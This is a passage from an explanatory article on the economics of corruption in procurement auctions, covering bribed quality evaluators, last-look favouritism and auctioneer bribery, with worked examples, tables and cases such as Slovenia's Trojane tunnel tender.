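The better firm then beats any rival offer whose bribe is up to 1.33 smaller than its own, or at least 0.67 larger. If it offers a bribe of 1, it beats rival bribes from 0 to 1 and from 1.67 to 2. These cover 1.33 of the possible range of 2, so it wins two thirds of the time. Every other bribe between 0 and 2 gives the same chance, which is why it is willing to choose at random. In general, its chance of winning is

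1/2 + Δ/(6m).

Each firm's margin is the best reply to the other's. If the better firm charges a margin of k, it wins with probability (2.67 − k)/2, so its expected profit is k(2.67 − k)/2. This is highest at k = 1.33, where it is 0.89. A margin of 0.67 would win every time but earn only 0.67.

The winner's bribe averages 1, so the better firm charges 6.33 on average when it wins, and the weaker firm 6.67. The buyer therefore pays an average of 6.44, which is 1.44 more than with an honest evaluator. The better firm also loses 0.11, as its profit falls from 1 to 0.89. Of the combined loss of 1.56, the evaluator receives 1, the weaker firm earns 0.22, and 0.33 is wasted because a third of the time the job costs 5 instead of 4.

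There may be other equilibria, but Burguet and Che prove that when m is above Δ/3, the weaker firm wins some of the time in every equilibrium. In the example, the better firm could win every time only by cutting its margin to zero, because otherwise its rival could profit by offering a slightly larger bribe. It would never do this, since it can earn at least 0.5 on average, whatever its rival does, by choosing its bribe at random between 0 and 2 and charging a margin of 1.

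The threshold of Δ/3 comes from a similar choice. If m is smaller than Δ, the better firm can win for certain without a bribe by quoting m less than its rival's cost, which leaves it a profit of Δ − m. Raising that price by a small amount ε brings in ε more, but since the rival's bribes are spread over a range of 2m, the firm then loses the contract with probability ε/(2m). The raise is profitable if Δ − m is less than 2m, which means m is above Δ/3. If m is below Δ/3, the better firm prefers to win every time.

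### Who gains as the evaluator's power grows

With the same two firms, the average results for different levels of manipulation power are as follows:

| | Honest | m = 0.2 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better firm wins | always | always | 67% | 56% |
| Buyer pays | 5.00 | 4.80 | 6.44 | 10.48 |
| Evaluator receives | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Better firm earns | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.85 |
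| Weaker firm earns | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| Cost of the job | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.44 |

An evaluator with little power to inflate scores helps the buyer. If m is 0.2, the better firm cuts its price to 4.80 so that its rival cannot win even with the false points, and no one pays a bribe. This result depends on which equilibrium the firms play. The better firm would earn just as much by offering a bribe and adding it to its price, and if that bribe averaged 0.2, the buyer would pay 5 again. Burguet and Che argue that even a slight risk of getting caught would make the firm choose not to bribe.

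A powerful evaluator raises even the better firm's profit. That profit is (3m + Δ)²/(18m), which exceeds the Δ it would earn with an honest evaluator once m is above (2 + √3)Δ/3, or about 1.24Δ. Undercutting a rival who might have the evaluator's support then takes such a large price cut that neither firm tries very hard, and both charge large margins. The better firm loses the contract nearly half the time but earns more when it wins. Corruption weakens competition as a cartel would, as it also does when officials let one firm revise its bid.

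Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how much the bribery harms the buyer. The better firm has reason to protest when m is 0.2, even though the buyer gains, but not when m is 3 and the buyer pays more than twice the honest price.

Most of the buyer's loss is a transfer. The waste is Δ times the weaker firm's chance of winning, and for a given m it is largest, at 3m/8, when Δ is 1.5m. Burguet and Che warn that the model leaves out slower damage, such as a weaker incentive to become the most efficient supplier.

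### More firms and other timings

Burguet and Che also test, separately, whether the result depends on there being only two firms and on the firms making all their offers at once. Suppose there are three firms with costs of 4, 5 and 6.5, and m is 2. The firm with a cost of 5 can again spread its bribes evenly between 0 and 4 and charge barely more than its cost plus the bribe. Any offer on which the cheapest firm avoids a loss beats at most three quarters of these combinations, and any such offer from the most expensive firm beats at most an eighth. At least an eighth of the combinations therefore beat both rivals' offers, so the middle firm wins some of the time. With three firms that are close enough in cost, the argument works whenever the middle firm's cost is below the average of the three. Burguet and Che found an exception with four firms, but it requires three of them to have exactly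 the same costs.

The firms might also see each other's prices before they offer bribes, and then the better firm does not always win. Suppose it did, with costs again at 4 and 5 and m still at 2. Its rival would have to be quoting its cost of 5, and the better firm would ask 7, the most that the evaluator's points can cover. But the rival could do better by asking just under 9. That price is within 2 of the better firm's, so the larger bribe would win, and the rival could afford to pay almost 4 while the better firm could afford only 3.

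If the firms instead see each other's bribes before they name their prices, the weaker firm gains by offering slightly more than the better one, because the 2 points it wins outweigh its cost disadvantage of 1. Both bribes would climb to 9, the most that the weaker firm could recover from the buyer. But when the better firm offers 9, the weaker firm does better to offer nothing, because the better firm then cannot charge less than 13 and the weaker firm can win with a price just under 11. So with either order of moves, the better firm cannot always win if m is greater than Δ.

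The weaker firm still wins sometimes if the evaluator's exaggeration grows smoothly with the difference between the bribes, instead of jumping to the full m for whoever bribes slightly more. The exaggeration might grow this way if larger lies are easier to detect. This holds as long as some bribe raises the weaker firm's score by more than the bribe and the firm's disadvantage combined.

### Less weight on quality, and no full handicap

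The buyer can respond by changing the formula. Burguet and Che consider a buyer who knows the firms' costs and can choose both the weight on quality and a handicap, a number of points the buyer adds to or subtracts from the better firm's score.

In the bridge example, a city with an honest evaluator should count quality at its full value and take 2.5 points from the better firm. The two firms are then equally strong, so the better firm has to sell at cost and the city gains the whole 5 million. If the evaluator is corrupt and m is 1, the same handicap is a mistake. Evenly matched firms gain the most from bribery, and the contract goes to each of them half the time. The city's average gains, in millions, are as follows:

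| Scoring rule | Honest evaluator | Corrupt evaluator, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight on quality, no handicap | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Full weight, better firm loses 2.5 points | 5.00 | 1.75 |
| Weight of 0.8, better firm gains 0.8 points | 2.40 | 3.20 |

The last rule is the best one against the corrupt evaluator. It gives the better firm an advantage of three times the evaluator's effective power, which is just enough to make the firm prefer winning with certainty. Here that advantage requires a bonus, which Burguet and Che call reverse handicapping. They find that a bonus is always necessary when the two firms are close enough in efficiency. In 1996 the European Commission argued that non-discriminatory procedures reduce the risk of corruption by giving officials fewer opportunities for it. Burguet and Che's model also supports not penalising a strong firm, but the aim is to stop the weaker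 firm from using bribes to become more competitive.

The weight on quality is below 1 because it also applies to false points. Under this kind of rule, the better firm earns twice the weight times m. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.9 reduces the value of the bridge after costs by only 0.05 million, but reduces the better firm's profit by 0.2 million. At 0.8, a further small cut would reduce both by the same amount. Che's 1993 paper also gives quality less weight, but because the buyer does not know the firms' costs, which is not a factor here.

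No city knows its suppliers' costs or how dishonest its evaluator is this precisely, so the practical advice is to be wary of quality scores and of penalties on a strong supplier. Wang (2020), in *Quality manipulation and limit corruption in competitive procurement*, reaches the same conclusion about quality when the evaluator also verifies what the winner delivers.

### When the favourite is known in advance

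Huang and Xia (2019), in *Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption*, doubt that firms compete for an evaluator's favour. They argue that open competition in bribes is nearly impossible where the legal system works well, and that the evaluator usually has a favourite before the auction begins.

South Korean prosecutors have alleged something close to open competition in bribes for contracts to supervise the construction of public buildings. According to Asia Business Daily's *Multiple Bribery Review Committee Members Indicted*, they charged 68 people, including 18 evaluators, and said that some evaluators had encouraged firms to raise their bribes or had taken money from several at once. In one case, an evaluator allegedly accepted 30 million won to rank a consortium first, then took 40 million from a rival and gave the rival the top score. The trial court convicted the evaluator,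 but an appeal court ruled the evidence inadmissible because prosecutors had found it with a warrant for a different offence. Financial News' *Supreme Court upholds acquittal of judge in bribery case* (2026) reports that the acquittal became final in August 2026. If the allegation was true, the firm that paid the larger bribe got the top score, as in Burguet and Che's model, but the evaluator also took the loser's money.

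The advice about quality can reverse when the favourite is fixed. Suppose the evaluator will add 3 false points to the weaker bridge firm's score. If the city counts quality at its true value, the weaker firm's 5 points are scored as 8. It wins at a price of 3 million, and the city gains 2 million. If the city instead counts each point as worth 1.2 million, the better firm offers 12 points at a cost of 7.2 million and can just match the favourite's inflated score. Huang and Xia assume that the better firm wins a tie, so it gets the contract at cost and the city gains 4.8 million, more than the 3.33 million it could get with an honest evaluator by adjusting the weight alone.

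The higher weight works because it raises the better firm's advantage faster than it raises the value of the false points. Both firms respond by offering higher quality, which costs the better firm less to provide.

A minimum quality standard can do slightly better still. If the city requires 10.24 points and takes the lowest price, the favourite can pass with only 7.24. But those points cost it 5.25 million, exactly what the better firm spends on the full 10.24, so the better firm wins and the city gains 5 million. Because the standard stops the favourite from offering the low quality that suits it best, the city buys only slightly more than the ideal 10 points, instead of 12.

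These gains are fragile. If the evaluator could add 3.1 points instead of 3, the favourite would win at the weight of 1.2 and the city would gain only 2.28 million. If the better firm were the favourite, it would charge 14.4 million for a bridge worth 12 million. Huang and Xia find that overstating quality can benefit the buyer only when the weaker firm is more likely to be the favourite. They also find that inviting more firms may help a corrupt firm, because extra competition shrinks the best honest firm's advantage but not the value of the false points.

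Huang and Xia disagree with Burguet and Che partly because they assume the buyer can do different things. Burguet and Che's buyer can give the better firm a bonus directly, so it can lower the weight on quality to make false points less valuable. Huang and Xia's buyer doesn't know which firm is better, so it has to use the weight both to favour the better firm and to limit the value of false points. Without the bonus, a higher weight can be justified even when firms compete in bribes. If m is 0.9 in the bridge example, Burguet and Che's formulas give the city 3.02 million at a weight of 1.08, provided that the better firm offers no bribe at that weight, and at most 2.66 million at any lower weight.

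Simulations based on Chinese government purchases also suggest caution about raising the weight on price. *Rigging the Scores* (Chen, 2024) studied auctions in which officials tailor the criteria to a chosen firm rather than inflate its marks. Chen estimated that raising the weight on price by 10 percentage points would lower the winner's price by about 8% in the auctions she classified as corrupt, with hardly any change in quality. In the honest ones, price would fall by about 3% and quality by 6.5%, leaving the public worse off. Across all the auctions, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. Huang's *An Empirical Study of Scoring Auctions and Quality Manipulation Corruption* found that bids in Chinese tenders for server rooms fit honest competition better than inflated quality scores.

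### Making points harder to buy

Real scoring formulas differ from the ones in these models, partly because buyers often cannot put a money value on quality. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter describe a typical formula in their 2006 survey. Each evaluator marks quality out of 100, and the buyer averages the marks. The cheapest offer gets 100 points for price, and an offer that costs twice as much gets 50. Quality counts for 80% of the total and price for 20%.

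With these weights, bribing one evaluator out of seven can let a firm charge much more. Suppose the cheapest offer is 27 and a firm quotes 40. An extra 20 marks from one evaluator would let the firm raise its price to about 48 without lowering its total score. If quality and price counted equally, the same 20 marks would let it charge only about 42.

Lengwiler and Wolfstetter suggest taking the median of the evaluators' marks instead of the average, so that one extreme mark matters less. In their example, proposal A is the best on true quality and price. A bribed evaluator gives its rival B 75 marks for quality and A only 46, and B wins on the average while A wins on the median. Even if that evaluator had reported the true qualities, though, A would have lost on the average, because the other evaluators' errors would have given a third proposal, C, a narrow victory. Their simulation of 10,000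 such auctions is better evidence. The best proposal won 23% of the auctions with the average and 47% with the median. With the median, the briber still won 43%, and the worst proposal won 10%, up from 4% with the average.

They also recommend drawing evaluators at random from a large pool after the bids are in, so that a firm cannot know whom to bribe. The Korean firms allegedly got around this sort of protection by using golf outings and gift certificates to court evaluators on a list. The firms and evaluators also allegedly agreed on secret marks that identified a firm's proposal, which defeated anonymous scoring.

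Another remedy is for the evaluator to announce the quality scores before the firms name their prices. Burguet and Che mention that the better firm would then win, but they call this unrealistic and say that no buyer does it. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter recommend almost the same thing, which is to publish the scores and then let the firms bid down their prices in an open auction. Each firm would then know how far it had to undercut its rival, so the weaker firm could no longer profit from being unpredictable. The evaluators' honesty would still matter, because a firm could win if its published score was inflated by more than the better firm's advantage.

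Rules meant to increase competition can make bribery more likely. Many agencies require a short-list of a fixed length, typically six firms, even when fewer good firms apply. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter call the firms that fill the remaining places potential "rotten apples", because a firm that cannot win on merit has the most to gain from a bribe. They advise keeping the length of the list flexible and having different people draw it up and score the proposals.

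In some cases the buyer can do without evaluators by using a formula that anyone can check. Since 1990 American highway agencies have awarded some repair contracts to the firm with the lowest total of its price plus a fixed daily cost of traffic delays for each day it says the work will take. If a day of delay costs $10,000, an offer of $1 million and 30 days beats one of $900,000 and 45 days, by $1.3 million to $1.35 million.

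## 2004 to 2010: favourites who see the other bids, and auctioneers who pick them late

When the winner is chosen by a formula that anyone can check, firms cannot bribe an official for a better quality score, but the official can still give one firm a last look at the other firms' bids. Compte and colleagues studied an official who opens the bids and then sells this right to the highest briber. Other economists studied auctions in which a favourite already has the right before anyone bids.

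A favourite of this kind is most likely where an agent deals repeatedly with the same bidders. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused several large insurance brokers, most prominently Marsh & McLennan, of rigging bids to steer contracts to bidders that paid them "contingent commissions". According to the 2005 version of Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's paper, these payments allegedly totalled about $845 million in 2003.

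### Bidding against a rival who goes last

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auctioneer shows the honest bidder's bid to the favourite, who matches it and wins whenever it is below the favourite's own value.

An honest bidder with value v who bids b now wins only if the favourite's value is below b, which happens with probability b. Her expected profit, b(v − b), is highest at b = v/2, which is also what she would bid in an honest auction. There, her rival bids half his value, so a bid of b wins with probability 2b. The last look halves her chance of winning at every bid, so it does not change which bid is best.

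If the favourite's value is 0.8 and the honest bidder's is 0.6, the honest bidder bids 0.3 and the favourite pays 0.3 instead of the 0.4 he would have bid. The result is the same as a post-bid price cut. If the values are reversed, the honest bidder bids 0.4, the favourite matches it, and 0.2 of value is lost because the favourite wins despite valuing the object less.

The wrong bidder wins when the favourite's value is less than the honest bidder's but more than half of it. This happens in one auction in four, and the favourite wins three auctions in four overall. When the wrong bidder wins, the loss averages 1/6, so the average over all auctions is 1/24, or about 6% of the total value. Whoever wins, the seller receives the honest bidder's bid, which averages 1/4 instead of 1/3.

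| Average amounts | Honest auction | One bidder has a last look |
|---|---|---|
| Seller receives | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Favourite and auctioneer keep | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Honest bidder keeps | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Total value | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The waste falls quickly as the number of honest bidders grows, because they shade their bids less and leave the favourite a narrower gap to exploit. With five bidders, the wrong bidder wins 16% of the time and the average loss is 0.013. With ten, the wrong bidder wins 9% of the time and the average loss is 0.004.

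This assumes that the honest bidders still take part. The last look halves the honest bidder's expected profit in the two-bidder example, from 0.167 to 0.083. If she had to spend 0.1 to prepare a bid before she knew her value, she would enter an honest auction but not this one. The favourite would then get the object for the lowest price the seller accepts.

In a second-price auction the last look is worthless, as the right to revise a bid was in the model of Compte and colleagues. Honest bidders therefore have no reason to change their bids either.

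A last look can also be legal. Leases, partnerships and contracts in professional sport often include an open right of first refusal. *Favoritism and Anonymity in Auctions* (Arozamena and Weinschelbaum, 2015) cites several papers that found cases where such a right increases the joint gains of the seller and the favoured bidder. The two-bidder example is one of these cases. The favourite and the auctioneer gain 0.125 between them and the seller loses 0.083, so if the seller openly sold the right for 0.1, both the seller and the buyer of the right would gain overall. Both gains would come at the honest bidder's expense, and the object would still go to the bidder who values it less a quarter of the time. If the auctioneer sold the right corruptly for the same price, he would collect the 0.1 instead of the seller.

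### When honest bidders only suspect a favourite

Bidders rarely know that a rival has a last look. In *The Effect of Corruption on Bidding Behavior in First-Price Auctions* (2004, published in a journal in 2009), Arozamena and Weinschelbaum assume that each honest bidder believes there is a favourite with some probability p. If half of all auctioneers are corrupt, and a corrupt one approaches one of the two bidders at random, a bidder who has not been approached should put the chance of facing a favourite at one in three.

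When values are spread evenly, the size of p makes no difference to the bids. A bid of b wins with probability 2b against an ordinary rival and b against a favourite, so its overall chance of winning is (2 − p)b. This is proportional to b whatever the value of p, so the best bid is still half the bidder's value.

For other distributions, the answer depends on the ratio F(v)/f(v), where F(v) is the chance that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) is the density, which measures how common values close to v are. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum proved that, for any number of bidders, honest bidders bid more as p rises if the ratio curves upwards, bid less if it curves downwards, and do not change their bids if it is a straight line. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 give a straight line, because the ratio is then v.

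The ratio matters because the honest bidder is competing with the favourite's value instead of the favourite's bid, which has two opposite effects. A given bid now beats only rivals of lower value, so her chance of winning is smaller, and getting past a slightly stronger rival raises it by a larger proportion. This gives her a reason to bid more. But an ordinary rival bids only a fraction of any increase in value, so raising her bid by a given amount gets her past a narrower range of values when she faces the favourite, which is a reason to bid less.

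The effect can be large when high values are rare. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that 37% of bidders have a value above 1 and only 2% have one above 4. In an honest auction with two bidders, nobody bids more than 1, and a bidder with a value of 4 bids 0.93 because bidding more would barely raise her chance of winning. If she knows that her rival has a last look, she bids 1.31, because she can then win only by bidding more than the rival's value, which has no upper limit.

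Under most standard distributions, bidders bid more against a favourite. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum find that the ratio curves upwards for the exponential, logistic and Pareto distributions, and for the normal distribution everywhere except more than six standard deviations below its mean. For bidders to bid less, high values must be common. If values near 1 are about seven times as common as values near 0, and the density grows exponentially in between, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.64 against a favourite instead of 0.66.

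More aggressive bids recover some of the seller's loss, but usually not all of it. In the exponential example, the seller receives 0.5 on average in an honest auction. A last look would lower the average to 0.36 if the honest bidder did not react, but she bids more, which raises it to 0.40. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum prove that the seller is always worse off when the distribution of values is "regular", meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v. In regular cases, no auction that always sells the object brings in more on average than one that gives it to the bidder with the highest value, and a last look sometimes gives it to someone else.

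They also found an irregular case in which corruption raises the seller's average revenue from 3 to 3.74. The distribution in that case has so many extreme values that its average is infinite, so the example shows that the exception is possible but gives sellers no reason to expect it.

The favourite and the auctioneer always gain from their agreement, however much the honest bidders raise their bids in response. If the honest bidders bid their full values, the favourite would be in the position of a bidder in a second-price auction, who earns the same on average as in an honest first-price auction. Honest bidders never bid that much, because they would earn nothing by winning, so the favourite earns more than in an honest auction.

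### The price of the last look

Unlike the table above, *Bribery and Favoritism by Auctioneers in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Burguet and Perry, 2007) treats the favourite and the auctioneer separately. In its procurement auction, the auctioneer lets a dishonest supplier cut its price to match an honest supplier's lower one, and takes a share of the gain as a bribe. The dishonest supplier can avoid the bribe by quoting a winning price from the start, but it cannot raise a quote that has already won.

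Burguet and Perry find that a larger bribe share makes the dishonest supplier bid more aggressively to win outright. The same happens in a sale with two bidders and evenly spread values. The honest bidder still bids half her value, because the favourite wins whenever his value is above her bid. If the auctioneer takes a share γ of the gain from matching, the favourite's best bid is a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of his value. He bids zero and relies on the last look if the auctioneer takes nothing, and he bids a third of his value if the auctioneer takes half. If the auctioneer takes everything, the favourite gains nothing from matching and bids half his value, as the honest bidder does.

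Some of the resulting bribes give the object to the bidder who values it more, when an honest auction would not. Suppose the share is a half, the favourite's value is 0.8 and the honest bidder's is 0.6. The favourite bids 0.27 and the honest bidder bids 0.30, so she would win if the auctioneer followed the rules. Instead, he pays a bribe to match her bid and wins. With the values reversed, he bids 0.2, she bids 0.4, and his bribe gives the object to the bidder who values it less. Burguet and Perry called these efficient and inefficient bribes in an earlier version of the paper.

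In this example the waste is 1/24 whatever the auctioneer's share, because the share does not affect who wins. It does affect the seller, who receives 0.25 on average when the auctioneer takes nothing, 0.29 when the share is a half, and 0.33, the same as in an honest auction, when the auctioneer takes everything. In that last case the whole loss falls on the honest bidder, who loses 0.083. Half of this goes to the auctioneer and half is wasted.

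Burguet and Perry find that bribery can lower the average price a buyer pays in a procurement auction below what it would be in an honest one. This happens when the dishonest supplier tends to have lower costs than the honest one and the bribe share is large enough. A buyer who checks only prices would then see no sign of a problem.

### Selling the favour before the auction

All this waste comes from assuming that the favourite is whoever happens to know the auctioneer. If the auctioneer sells the favour instead, the strongest bidder should be willing to pay the most for it. Koç and Neilson (2008), in *Interim bribery in auctions*, analyse an auctioneer who asks bidders for a bribe before they bid, and promises to lower the bid of anyone who pays and then wins. They find that a bidder pays only if their value is above a certain cutoff, that the bidder with the highest value still wins, and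 that bidders earn the same on average as in an honest auction.

Suppose the auctioneer asks each of two bidders for a bribe of 1/9, and a winner who has paid it gets the object for the second-highest bid. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with a value of exactly 2/3 is indifferent to paying, and anyone with a higher value strictly prefers to pay. If the bidder at 2/3 doesn't pay, she bids 1/3 and wins two thirds of the time, for an expected profit of 2/9. If she pays, she wins equally often at an average price of 1/6, for an expected profit of 1/3 before the bribe and 2/9 after it.

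Bidders who pay the bribe bid their full values and the others bid half of theirs, so the bidder with the highest value always wins. The auctioneer earns 0.074 on average, the most a fixed bribe can bring in here, and the seller's revenue falls by the same amount, to 0.26. The seller is about as badly off as with a fixed favourite, but there is no waste from the item going to a bidder who values it less.

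Competition for the favour can also remove the inefficiency. According to Lengwiler and Wolfstetter, an earlier version of Burguet and Perry's paper included a variation in which the bidders offer the auctioneer bribes to become the favourite. The strongest bidder offers the most and so gets the position.

Lengwiler and Wolfstetter find this implausible because an auctioneer who approaches every bidder creates too many witnesses, the same objection they raised to the model of Compte and colleagues. That is a good reason to doubt that most officials work this way, but some auctioneers have sold favours in advance. Koç mentions that Mafia families bidding for corporate waste-disposal contracts in New York City sometimes paid for an "undertaker's look" at the other bids before making their own. The sellers presumably had little fear that these bidders would report them to the police.

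A strong firm may also have a reason not to bribe. *To Bribe or Not in a Procurement Auction under Disparate Corruption Pressure* (Fan, Chen and Tang, 2020) models a small firm that always bribes for a last look and a larger firm, usually with lower costs, that can choose whether to bribe. If both bribe, neither has a last look, but the small firm learns of the large firm's decision, infers the large firm's costs from it, and bids more aggressively. Fan and colleagues conclude that the large firm should refuse to bribe whatever its costs, even though this leaves the small firm with a last look.

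The small firm has to pay a bribe to see the large firm's quote before bidding, which limits how much this last look hurts the large firm. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that such bribes come to 3% to 5% of the price. At 5%, a small firm with a cost of 76 would lose money by matching any quote below 80. The paper finds that the large firm earns more than in an honest auction when its cost advantage or the bribe is large enough.

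In Koç and Neilson's model the strongest bidders buy the favour, while in Fan and colleagues' model the strongest firm turns it down. The main difference is secrecy. In the example with a bribe of 1/9, no bidder knows whether the other has paid, so paying reveals nothing to a rival. Fan and colleagues' result also assumes only two firms with evenly spread costs, because the auction is very hard to solve otherwise.

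### Picking a partner after the bids are open

An auctioneer who waits until the bids are in can choose the most profitable partner and make only one illegal proposal. The auctioneer in the price-cut models also waited, but always approached the highest bidder. In Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's 2010 paper, the auctioneer can approach either of the top two bidders. The highest bidder may lower their bid to the second-highest bid, or the second-highest bidder may raise theirs to match the top bid. The partner keeps a fixed share of the gain and the auctioneer takes the rest. If the bidder refuses, the auctioneer follows the official rules.

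No other deal with a single partner is worth making. The auctioneer has to publish the winning price, so anyone but the highest bidder has to match the top bid to be a credible winner. The third-highest bidder could also do this, but values the object less than the second-highest bidder does, so there would be less to share.

Call the two highest bids b₁ and b₂. A price cut frees b₁ − b₂. The gain from a match depends on what the object is worth to the second-highest bidder, which the auctioneer does not know directly but can infer, since everybody uses the same bidding rule and higher values lead to higher bids. If the inferred value is x₂, a match creates a gain of x₂ − b₁. The auctioneer therefore proposes a match when

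x₂ − b₁ > b₁ − b₂.

Equivalently, b₁ is below (x₂ + b₂)/2, the midpoint between the second bidder's bid and value, so matches happen when the top two bids are close and the bidders have shaded them heavily.

If bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.6 bid half those values, a match again gains twice as much as a price cut, so the auctioneer chooses the match. If the lower value is 0.5 instead, the bids are 0.4 and 0.25. A price cut then gains 0.15 and a match only 0.1, so the auctioneer chooses the cut. With bids of half the value, the auctioneer chooses a match whenever the lower value is more than two thirds of the higher one, which happens in a third of all auctions.

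Bidders who expect this will not bid half their values, however. The chance of paying less than they bid pushes bids up, as it does with the price cut alone. The chance of a match pushes bids down, because a runner-up may still win and because a low bid suggests a low value. Suppose the top bid is 0.5, the runner-up's value is 0.6, and the auctioneer takes 30% of the gain from a match. A runner-up whose bid reflects the true value owes a bribe of 0.03. If the runner-up instead bids as if the value were 0.55, the bribe is 0.015, provided that the auctioneer still proposes the match.

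These pressures make the equilibrium too complicated for a formula, so Lengwiler and Wolfstetter computed it numerically for evenly spread values. If the auctioneer takes a fifth of the gain, their equations imply that two bidders with fairly low values each bid about 80% of their value. Values of 0.5 and 0.4 give bids of about 0.40 and 0.32. A match would gain next to nothing, so the auctioneer proposes a price cut and the bidder with the higher value wins. If the two bidders had bid half their values, 0.25 and 0.20, the auctioneer would have proposed a match.

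For two bidders, the average results are as follows:

| Auctioneer's share γ | Seller receives (price cut only) | Seller receives (cut or match) | Auctioneer receives (cut or match) | Value lost (cut or match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.256 | 0.236 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 0.39 | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.095 | 0.019 |

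When the auctioneer's share is zero, everybody bids their full value and there is nothing to gain from a match. As the share rises, bidders shade more, the gap between the second bidder's value and the top bid widens, and matches become more frequent. The waste is still at most 0.019, less than half of the 0.042 wasted with a fixed favourite. But the seller can lose more than with a fixed favourite, which leaves the seller with at least 0.25.

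The table stops at 0.39 because Lengwiler and Wolfstetter found no equilibrium of this kind beyond it. When they raised the share by another 0.0001, the error in their solution grew by a factor of more than 10,000. The limit is about 0.50 with three bidders, 0.55 with five and 0.60 with ten. If the auctioneer takes a larger share, bidders have too much reason to disguise their values, and a higher value no longer reliably means a higher bid. The paper leaves open what happens then. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter also note that a numerical solution cannot prove that an equilibrium exists, though bidders who followed theirs would make only tiny mistakes.

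Bidders also gain from the corruption, and they gain more when the auctioneer takes a larger share. At a share of 0.39, the two bidders together earn about 0.02 more than in an honest auction. This follows from the rule that kept their profits unchanged under the price cut: a bidder's expected profit grows with their value at a rate equal to their chance of winning. Matches shift some of the chance of winning from high-value bidders to low-value ones. Each bidder's expected profit adds up the chances of winning at all values below their own, so everyone gains except a bidder with the highest possible value, for whom the extra chances at low values and the missing ones at high values cancel out.

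Lengwiler and Wolfstetter conclude that this corruption is hard to fight, because only the auctioneer and the winner hold firm evidence of it and both profit. Bidders gain at most about 6% over their profit in an honest auction, so a modest risk of punishment, which the model leaves out, would probably outweigh their gain, though the auctioneer has much more at stake.

Competition helps the seller here too. If the auctioneer's share is 0.3, the average waste falls from 0.011 with two bidders to 0.003 with five and 0.002 with ten. The auctioneer's income falls from 0.074 to 0.047 and 0.026. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter say they have no compelling explanation for the drop in income and suspect it may be peculiar to evenly spread values. One plausible reason is that with more bidders the top two values are closer together and bidders shade their bids less, so there is less to gain from either cutting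 or matching a bid.

A model in which the auctioneer can only cut the price understates the seller's loss, especially when there are few bidders. With two bidders and a share of 0.39, the seller loses 28% of the honest revenue in such a model, and 40% if the auctioneer can also arrange a match. With ten bidders and a share of 0.3, the losses are 3.2% and 3.9%. The seller never receives less than the top bid when a match takes place, so the extra loss comes entirely from bidders bidding less.

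In the 2005 version of their paper, Lengwiler and Wolfstetter show that bidders in a second-price auction bid at least their full values, because a runner-up can hope for a bribe to withdraw. The top bid is therefore always more than the object is worth to the runner-up, so the runner-up never wants to match it. That leaves only the price cut, which does not change who wins.

### The tunnel through the Trojane hill

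Lengwiler and Wolfstetter write that the Slovenian tunnel tender of 1999, in which somebody swapped SCT's yellow diskette for a pink one, "perfectly fits" their analysis. Grassetto had bid 2,845 million tolars and SCT 2,945 million. A corrupt auctioneer could have invited Grassetto to raise its price to SCT's, for an extra 100 million. Letting SCT match Grassetto's bid was more profitable if SCT could do the work for less than 2,745 million, because SCT would then earn more than 100 million at that price.

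The fit is not quite perfect. SCT's new bid of 2,764 million tolars was 81 million below Grassetto's, and the conspirators could have shared that money by matching Grassetto's price exactly. They may have thought that two identical bids would look suspicious, though a much smaller price difference would have avoided that.

The case also weakens the argument that nobody who knows about a match wants to expose it, because a match always leaves a losing bidder who offered the best price. Grassetto knew what it had bid, and a video of the opening showed SCT's original diskette. Bidders who see only the final price have less evidence, which is why *Detecting Auctioneer Corruption*, a study of Russian procurement, looks for favourites in the order that bids arrive.

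Grassetto kept the contract. In January 2000 the Slovenian Press Agency (STA) reported in *The Trojane Tunnel to be Built by Italians* that the motorway company DARS had unofficially rejected complaints from SCT and an Austrian competitor. The agency gave the tunnel's length as 2.9 kilometres, while Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's account gives one kilometre. STA's *DARS looking at possible EUR 10m court-ordered payment to Italian builder* (2019) reported that a court had ordered DARS to pay Grassetto €10 million after a 13-year legal dispute over costs, and that DARS said it would appeal. Grassetto had sued for €54 million, more than four times the roughly $12.5 million it had bid.

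## 2002 to 2021: corruption after the award, in inspection and contract renegotiation

Grassetto won the Trojane tunnel contract, but the argument over money went on for years. After an auction, somebody still has to check the work and agree to any changes. Even if the auction was honest, the winning firm can bribe an inspector to accept poor work or an official to approve extra payments. A firm that expects such help can also bid lower than its rivals, so corruption planned for after the auction can decide who wins it.

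### An official who picks the winner and checks the work

Celentani and Ganuza (2002), in *Corruption and competition in procurement*, study an official who both handles the bids and certifies quality. The buyer cares about quality as well as price and publishes a scoring formula. The official has already decided whether to be corrupt, which takes a one-off personal effort because contacts take time to build. A corrupt official approaches one firm at random, learns its costs and demands a bribe. In return, the official replaces the firm's bid with a winning one and later certifies the promised quality, although the firm delivers only a bare minimum.

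A firm that refuses to pay a bribe can still compete in an honest auction, so the most the official can demand is the firm's expected profit from the corrupt deal minus its expected profit from an honest auction. Suppose the contract pays 100, the minimal job costs 40, the expected penalty is 20, and the firm's expected profit from an honest auction, including the chance of losing, is 12. The official can then demand up to 100 − 40 − 20 − 12 = 28. The buyer pays the usual price, because an unusual price might prompt an investigation, and gets poor work from a firm chosen at random.

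The buyer does not know whether the official is corrupt, but knows how likely it is. Since the promised quality does not always arrive, the buyer gives quality less weight in the formula. If a quarter of officials are corrupt, the best weight is a quarter lower. Honest officials have to use the same formula, so the buyer also gets less quality when the official is honest.

### When more firms mean more corruption

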